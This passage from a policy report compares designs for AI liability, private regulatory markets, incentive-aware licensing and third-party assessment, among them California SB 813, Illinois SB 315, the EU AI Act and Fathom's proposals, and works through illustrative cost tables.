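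Making certification a complete defence against liability is risky. Suppose a developer's product causes $10 million of harm a year, and courts make the developer pay for all of it. Safeguards that cost $6 million would prevent $8 million of that harm, so the developer adopts them. If a certificate protected the developer from every claim, liability would no longer give it a reason to do so.

| Situation | What the developer does | Developer's total cost | Harm to others | Compensation |
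|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no safe harbour | Adopts the safeguards | $8 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Safe harbour, strict certificate | Adopts the safeguards to qualify | $6 million plus the fee | $2 million | None |
| Safe harbour, lenient certificate | Buys the certificate and drops the safeguards | The fee | $10 million | None |

If the certificate is lenient, the safe harbour makes things worse than having no certificate. If it is strict, the safe harbour doesn't help here, because the developer would have adopted the safeguards anyway. It could help if victims often failed to prove their claims, or if courts were unpredictable and a clear standard helped developers decide what to do.

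A safe harbour is also a weak reward where safety matters most, because a developer gains little from protection against claims it could never have paid in full.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a different kind of safe harbour, which would protect auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow good practice. Without this protection, a researcher who breaks into a model to show that it is insecure may be sued. The protection could produce more honest information without reducing developers' liability to the people they harm.

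### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, combines several of these measures. The government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could show how they would achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licences of those that didn't achieve the outcomes.

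Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves aren't accountable to the public. Under their plan, specialists would make the technical decisions and elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable. The plan seems best suited to harms that people can count. For example, a government could limit injuries per million trips in self-driving taxis and check the limit against hospital records, but it couldn't check a limit on the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe this way.

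Developers would also prefer a lenient regulator, and private regulators would compete for their business. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study this problem using evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread as others copy them. In their model, AI companies either act safely or take risks to get ahead, and private regulators either spend money on good detection or save it. The government decides how to reward the regulators.

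Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", in which the government rewards a regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. They warn against paying a regulator a bounty each time it catches a company behaving unsafely. Companies will learn which regulators are thorough and behave well under them, so the thorough regulators will catch nobody and earn no bounties.

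In an invented example of how the two rules work, thorough detection costs a regulator $200,000 a year. Companies follow the rules under a thorough regulator but break them once a year under a lax one, which has a 10% chance of noticing. The bounty and the vigilant reward are both $1 million.

| How the government pays | Thorough regulator earns | Lax regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each violation caught | –$200,000 | $100,000 |
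| Vigilant reward, if the government discovers half of missed violations | $800,000 | $550,000 |
| Vigilant reward, if the government discovers a tenth of missed violations | $800,000 | $910,000 |

Private regulators profit from being lax under a bounty and from being thorough under a vigilant reward, but the vigilant reward has this effect only if the government discovers more than about 22% of the violations that a regulator misses. So the government can't hand over all the technical work. It needs enough expertise of its own to check a substantial share of the private regulators' verdicts, much as the independent technicians did in Gujarat.

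### Rules that only compliant developers would accept

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask whether a regulator could write rules that would lead unsafe companies to stay out of the market. In their model, a company pays a fee to enter the market and gets a licence that limits its revenue based on its AI system's test results. Ideally, the set of licences would be profitable for every company that meets the regulator's requirement and unprofitable for all others.

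Suppose the fee is $15 million and a company that passes can earn up to $250 million. An unsafe company will stay away only if its chance of passing is below

$15 million / $250 million = 6%

If passing were worth $10 billion, the test could let through no more than 0.15% of unsafe systems. So the more money a company can make from a dangerous model, the more accurate the test must be or the higher the fee must be. But a fee high enough to deter a large developer might keep small, safe developers out of the market.

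Singh and colleagues then prove that the ideal licences exist only for certain requirements. Roughly, if two systems both fail a requirement, a random mixture of them must fail too. (There is also a technical condition about borderline cases.) Many sensible requirements don't have this property. For example, a rule might require a chatbot to answer more than 70% of questions correctly in both English and Spanish. If one model gets 95% right in English and 50% in Spanish, and another gets the reverse, both fail. But a company that sends each question to one of the two at random will get 72.5% in both languages and pass without improving either model.

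No set of licences can handle this case perfectly, because any licence generous enough to attract the mixture would also attract at least one of the failing models. Suppose that under some licence the first model would earn $14 million on average and the second $12 million, so neither would recover the $15 million fee. The mixture would then earn about $13 million, so it would stay out too, although it meets the requirement.

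The regulator could accept this and exclude some companies that comply, or it could change the requirement, for instance by setting a minimum for average performance across the two languages. Mixing wouldn't help a company under that rule, but a chatbot that was excellent in English and poor in Spanish might pass. The result is a problem for regulators who prefer checklists, because a list of separate minimum standards will usually allow this kind of mixing even if each standard would work well by itself.

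In one experiment, the regulator wanted to exclude image classifiers that identified birds partly by the background. A model trained to avoid this shortcut eventually earned the maximum revenue of 250 units, while an ordinary model never recovered its fee of 15. This demonstrates the method well for a flaw that shows up in a few hundred test images. The theory assumes that companies act rationally and that the test samples the behaviour the regulator cares about, so it offers less help with a failure too rare to appear in any test.

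### How the designs compare

The table shows where the main designs stood in early December 2026, except that the entry for Illinois gives the position in July.

| Design | Status | Who approves the assessors | Who chooses and pays them | Is an outside assessment required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026, with criteria due by January 1, 2028 | A state agency | The company | No |
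| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature, awaiting signature | No licensing system | The developer | Yes, yearly for large frontier developers |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | A federal centre | The developer, from a licensed list | Yes, twice a year for large frontier developers |
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 | National authorities | The provider | For some biometric systems |
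| UK roadmap | Policy since September 2025 | Professional certification planned first | The company | No |
| Clearinghouse | Proposal, September 2026 | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, with industry fees | No, companies opt in |
| Auditor of auditors | Proposal, January 2026 | A non-profit with government oversight | Open, though its supporters want alternatives to payment by the developer | Not by itself |

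Several American designs rely on *independent verification organizations*, private assessors that a government has approved. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, sponsored SB 813. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026 (Fathom, 2026), and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

Under California's law, the state will approve assessors that show expertise, manage conflicts of interest and disclose their methods, and it can suspend those that mislead it. Approved assessors must report changes to their funding each year. But developers don't have to hire one. The final law also dropped an earlier plan for a state commission to set safety standards for AI systems, so approved assessors will largely use their own tests.

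The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Each design looks vulnerable to at least one of these problems. The EU's notified bodies will examine face recognition, but not the internal models of a frontier developer. The Illinois bill and the federal draft focus on catastrophes, so they do little for someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool. The early drafts of SB 813 came closest to protecting companies at the public's expense. The final version avoids this but gives developers less reason to take part.

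The clearinghouse is the only design in the table that clearly takes the choice of assessor away from the developer. The federal draft is stronger on enforcement because an assessor that found an imminent threat would have to tell the US Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene. A law that combined the two would fix more of the problems than either would alone.

### Direct regulation or voluntary assessment

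Some people want the government to decide which models are safe enough to release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that AI needs something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under his proposal, which the California committee's analysis quotes, private outside assessors would have to test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, which no customer could do.

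Others would have a public body do the testing as well. A government tester doesn't need the developer's repeat business, and can be given secret information about weapons or foreign hackers. But it would need to hire people whom AI companies pay very well. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to party politics. It concludes that the government should oversee private auditors instead. However, the clearinghouse would be a federal body and might face the same pressure.

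Supporters of voluntary assessment worry that governments will lock in the wrong rules. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the proposed commission partly on the grounds that the commission's seven members couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. It pointed to established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. The objection is reasonable, but a standard that takes years to write may describe obsolete models. The Chamber's members would also have to follow the rules, so they have an interest in weak ones.

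The White House accord is voluntary for frontier developers, and OpenAI's proposals fall between a voluntary and a mandatory system. According to Fathom, OpenAI would have developers hire their own auditors and would give the government an advisory role in releases but no power to block them. A voluntary system can start quickly, and assessors can learn from their mistakes before their methods become law. But it depends on developers continuing to take part when the results are bad.

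Fathom itself would make assessment compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary injuries and property damage. This makes economic sense because customers and insurers will pay mainly to prevent their own losses. Fathom also thinks competition between assessors suits voluntary assessment better than compulsory assessment. If developers must be assessed and can choose their assessor, the most lenient approved assessor may get the most business. Fathom leaves open whether there should be a single assessor instead, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient one but leave nobody to expose that assessor's mistakes.
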